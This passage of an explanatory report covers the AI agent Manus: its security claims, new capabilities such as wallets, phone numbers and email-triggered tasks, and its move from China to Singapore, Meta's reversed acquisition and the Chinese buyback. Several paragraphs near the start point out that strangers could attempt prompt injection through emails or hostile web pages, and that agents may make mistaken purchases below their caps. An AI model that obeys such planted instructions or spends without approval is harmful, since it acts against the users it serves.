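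The company's own pages are mostly about data. In April 2026 Manus' *Security* page listed SOC 2 reports, in which outside auditors assess how a company protects customer data, and ISO certificates for managing information security and privacy. It also mentioned encryption, employee background checks and penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a company's systems. A Manus help article describes safeguards in general terms and warns that no online service "can be 100% secure". Manus' *Privacy Policy* covers matters such as when the company shares data with authorities. In August 2026 Manus' *A Note to Our Users* said the company would delete some users' data as it separated from Meta.

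All this matters to someone who uploads twenty résumés, but it doesn't show how often Manus buys the wrong thing or follows instructions from a hostile web page. A search of manus.im for safety pages, covering the period up to December 2026, found no frontier safety framework, system card or record of incidents. The search may have missed something, for example in the terms of service or a separate trust portal.

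Meanwhile the agents have gained more ways to act. Those with their own phone numbers and wallets run in Cue, a separate app that the company released alongside Manus 2.0 in September 2026. *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a Cue agent can take the user's calls, send messages and order at a restaurant once the user scans its QR code. Several agents can share a group chat and pass work to one another. They keep working after the user logs out, according to TMTPost's *Cue一周实测*, a Chinese review based on a week's use. Phoenix New Media reported that Xiao wrote that something with all this equipment and enough intelligence could perhaps be called a "person".

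The stated limit on spending is a cap that users set in advance on each agent's wallet. This is a real guardrail, and easier to understand than most. Unlike Operator's confirmations, though, a cap by itself allows every purchase below it, including mistaken ones. Someone with five agents could also lose the sum of all five caps. In the charger example, a cap would limit what the user spent but wouldn't prevent the fire. It also wouldn't stop an agent from sending a damaging email or giving out private information over the phone.

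Manus 2.0 can also start a task by itself when a new email or Slack message arrives. A stranger may therefore be able to attempt a prompt injection by writing to the user, even while nobody is watching the agent.

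## The move to Singapore and the sale to Meta that China reversed

In April 2025, a month after Manus launched, the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. The deal valued the company at about $500 million, roughly five times its value at the end of 2024.

### The Treasury review

Since January 2025, the Outbound Investment Security Program has required American investors to notify the Treasury when they put money into AI and other sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", which include China. Benchmark did not notify the Treasury about its investment in Manus. Other investors attacked the deal publicly, and Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital wrote that it "makes zero sense". The Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the requirement applied to the investment and, if not, why not, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark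 Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025).

By May, Benchmark's lawyers had advised that the rule did not apply. They argued that the money would not advance AI in China because Manus trained no foundation model and only fine-tuned some of those it used. Critics had already called Manus a "wrapper" for relying on models it had not trained. The lawyers also argued that Manus was not technically a Chinese company. Its parent was a Cayman Islands company, its employees worked in the US, Singapore and Japan as well as China, and it kept its data on Western companies' servers outside China. Either argument would have been enough if sound, because the rule requires both a sensitive technology and a link to a country of concern.

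The Cayman argument looks weak. The rules expressly include Chinese subsidiaries of offshore holding companies, according to Clyde & Co's *U.S. Issues Final Rules Regulating U.S. Outbound Investments* (2024), a law firm's guide evidently updated after the Manus deal. Most of Manus's engineers were also still in China.

The wrapper argument was stronger, though it fitted awkwardly with the company's publicity, which had presented Manus as a possible glimpse of AGI. Semafor noted that Ji, the chief scientist, had claimed on X that the agent showed "emergent capabilities". In 2024 he had also published open-source models intended to reproduce o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Semafor suggested that with more money, Manus might improve reasoning techniques without training a large model from scratch. This was only a possibility, and Ji's post was weak evidence of what the company was doing. But the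 rule was new and the Treasury had hardly enforced it, so nobody could be sure how officials would treat a company that improved AI mainly through the software around a model.

The question was never answered publicly. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that the review had largely faded as a concern in Washington once Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore.

### Leaving China

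The three founders moved to Singapore in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*, which cites The Information. The move shifted people and control into an existing corporate structure. TMTPost's *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* dates the Singapore company to August 2023 and says the Cayman parent owned all of it.

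In early July, TMTPost reported that more than 40 core technical employees had transferred to Singapore and that the company had begun laying off the rest of its staff in China. TMTPost put the headcount in China at around 120, but it is unclear whether that included the people who had moved. The company offered the employees it was laying off severance ranging from the legal minimum plus three months' pay to twice the minimum. It was also recruiting engineers in Singapore for 8,000 to 16,000 Singapore dollars a month. The Decoder mentions new offices in Tokyo and San Mateo, California.

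Manus also withdrew from the Chinese internet. By 11 July its accounts on Weibo and Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app, were empty, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025). The company had deleted its March post about the partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team, and a former employee told a Chinese news site that the project was off. Its WeChat account disappeared as well. A few days earlier the Manus website had still described a Chinese version as "under development". By 13 July visitors saw the message "Manus is not available in your region", according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Second DeepSeek' Manus Halts Service Development in China*, which cited Hong Kong coverage.

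The withdrawal was not complete, because Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, the company Xiao had founded in April 2022, continued to exist.

### Capital, models and trust

The company said it had restructured to focus on its core business and work more efficiently, according to Yicai Global's *Developer of Viral AI Agent Manus Restructures Teams, Cites Efficiency Push*. Putting the engineers in one office may well have been more efficient, but that would not explain why the company deleted its social media accounts. Outside reports focused on three other motives.

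Access to American capital was one reason for the move. MLex's *Manus AI shifts global base to Singapore amid US-China tensions* (2025) described those tensions as a threat to that access. HeyGen, which makes AI video software, had responded to the same pressure by moving from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and asking its Chinese investors to sell their shares to American ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xiao and his co-founders had turned down money from several Chinese local governments because they feared scrutiny in Western markets. But Benchmark invested while Butterfly Effect was still in China, so the move could have helped only with the Treasury review and with later investors.

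The second motive was access to American models. According to TMTPost, investors believed that Manus had to relocate to keep using ChatGPT and Claude. Shen Meng, an analyst at Xiang Song Capital, told the publication that agent companies were more exposed to restrictions on access to such models than companies that developed their own. TMTPost also cites a source close to the company who attributed the move to a shortage of Nvidia chips. This explanation is less convincing for a startup that paid Anthropic for access to the main model it used, though fine-tuning Qwen would have required some chips.

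Anthropic offered Claude in Singapore but not in mainland China, though Butterfly Effect had been able to build on Claude while most of its engineers were in China. In September 2025, two months after the layoffs, Anthropic tightened its terms. It barred companies controlled by firms from China or other unsupported places, including any company more than half owned by such firms, wherever they operated. Being based in Singapore was therefore no longer enough. Butterfly Effect's shareholders at that point included Benchmark, the Chinese internet company Tencent and two Chinese venture capital firms, HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China) and ZhenFund. It is unclear how much each of them held, or whether Anthropic ever applied the rule to Manus.

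The third motive was customers' trust. Manus was aimed at the American market, and The Decoder observed that people there increasingly saw Chinese connections as a risk. Such distrust could hurt a company whose product was supposed to make purchases, as Dean Ball's refusal to give Manus his card details shows.

All three motives probably played a part, and they explain different steps. Blocking mainland users made sense for a product that ran on Claude. Deleting the company's Weibo posts looks more like an effort to seem less Chinese, since no supplier or investor rule required it.

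The strategy divided opinion in China, where officials had been celebrating the company in March. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, investors and technologists were excited about a new playbook for startups. Others were sceptical early on, and the headline of a July commentary in The Star, *Manus AI’s ‘de-China’ playbook is a trap* (2025), proved fairly accurate when China reversed the sale to Meta.

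### Meta's purchase and the order to undo it

Meta announced at the end of December 2025 that it would buy Manus. News outlets put the price at more than $2 billion. Phoenix New Media's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资* (2026) ranks it as Meta's third-largest acquisition. Manus had reported about $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Xiao said that Manus would join Meta "without changing how Manus works or how decisions are made". Meta said that Manus would close its remaining operations in China.

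In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce announced a review of whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfer and foreign investment. The authorities noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026). In March, The Washington Post reported that China had barred Manus executives from leaving the country. The move to Singapore offered the executives no protection from the ban once they travelled back to China.

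On 27 April the office for security reviews of foreign investment at China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. China rarely does this to a completed acquisition. Meta replied that the deal had complied with the law and that it expected "an appropriate resolution", but it soon began to separate the two businesses.

One official objection was that Butterfly Effect had moved to Singapore without Chinese regulatory approval, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026). Critics call it "Singapore-washing" when a Chinese company takes a Singapore address but keeps its ties to China. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, saw the case as a sign that Beijing would no longer let companies get around its rules in this way.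 *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* interprets the order more broadly, as a claim over strategically important technology that Chinese engineers had developed in China. It adds that other startups founded in China dropped their plans to move.

The relocation at first quieted criticism in Washington, and Manus kept its American customers and grew quickly. The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* calls the relocation a workaround that did not work, which is true of the founders' attempt to sell the whole company to Meta, an American buyer.

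### Back to Chinese owners

By mid-June 2026, Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus and was separating the two companies' operations. Manus's early investors planned to buy it back for $2 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Tencent would hold the largest stake but less than half of the company.

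On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. Users had until 24 August to save their work, so the government order directly affected people who had no part in the dispute. Manus formally resumed independent operation on 1 September. On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced a new funding round of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. It disclosed neither the valuation nor its plans for the money, according to TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026). Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026) cites an earlier Bloomberg report for the $4 billion valuation.

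| Date | Transaction | Reported value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Benchmark leads a $75 million round | About $500 million |
| December 2025 | Meta announces its purchase | More than $2 billion |
| Summer 2026 | Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund buy out Meta | About $2 billion |
| October 2026 | Boyu and IDG lead a round of more than $500 million | About $4 billion |

If these figures are right, the early investors got a bargain. They paid roughly what Meta had paid, although annual recurring revenue had risen from about $100 million at the time of Meta's purchase to between $400 million and $500 million by June 2026. Meta was selling under a government order, so it had little power to demand more. But part of the growth may not last without Meta. Phoenix New Media's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper report that Meta's advertising system had contributed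 to it.

Tencent is now the largest outside investor. Phoenix New Media's *一天收到上千份简历* (2026) says that Tencent took over Benchmark's stake during the buyback, presumably the shares Benchmark had sold to Meta. None of the investors that the company named in October is American, so Anthropic's ownership rule is more relevant than it was in 2025. Tencent alone may hold less than half of the company, but the Chinese investors together could hold more than half, depending on how much the founders and staff own. If they do, Anthropic's terms would bar Manus from using Claude even in Singapore.

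The company is also rebuilding in China. Ke Yang (2026), a reporter for National Business Daily, found the plan in a 28 September post from a WeChat account registered to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, the company that had stayed in China. According to the post, Butterfly Effect was hiring a team to build a product for the mainland and working with Chinese model developers. On the day Butterfly Effect announced the October round, it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing.

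Manus has considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a stock market listing in Hong Kong. A source told AsiaOne that the listing process would not begin before 2027 (*Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026).

### Which government could hold the company to account

At the launch, China had the most direct power over Butterfly Effect, because the company's offices and most of its staff were there. The move brought the headquarters and the company that runs Manus under Singapore's laws. American courts and regulators kept whatever power they have over foreign firms that sell to Americans. The neighbour in Chicago whose flat burned down because of a charger that Manus bought would probably find it easier to pursue a company in Singapore than one in Beijing. Meta's ownership might have helped the neighbour more, because Meta is a large American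 company, although a parent company is not automatically liable for what its subsidiary does.

After Manus had left China and stopped serving anyone there, the Chinese government could still stop the company's executives from travelling and decide who owned the company. It did not use this power to set rules for how the agent behaved.

The American review was similarly narrow. The Treasury asked whether Benchmark's money might speed up the development of sensitive technology in China. The Chinese reviews dealt with exports, technology transfer, foreign investment and national security. "National security" could include dangers from an AI agent, but the reported grounds concerned who controlled the technology and the engineers. Neither government is known to have examined whether Manus spends money without the user's approval or how often it follows instructions planted in a web page. Washington's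 loss of interest and Beijing's decision to block the sale are therefore not evidence about the agent's safety.

The planned mainland product may lead to the first official check of the software itself, because it would presumably have to go through the same registration as the Chinese version of Monica.
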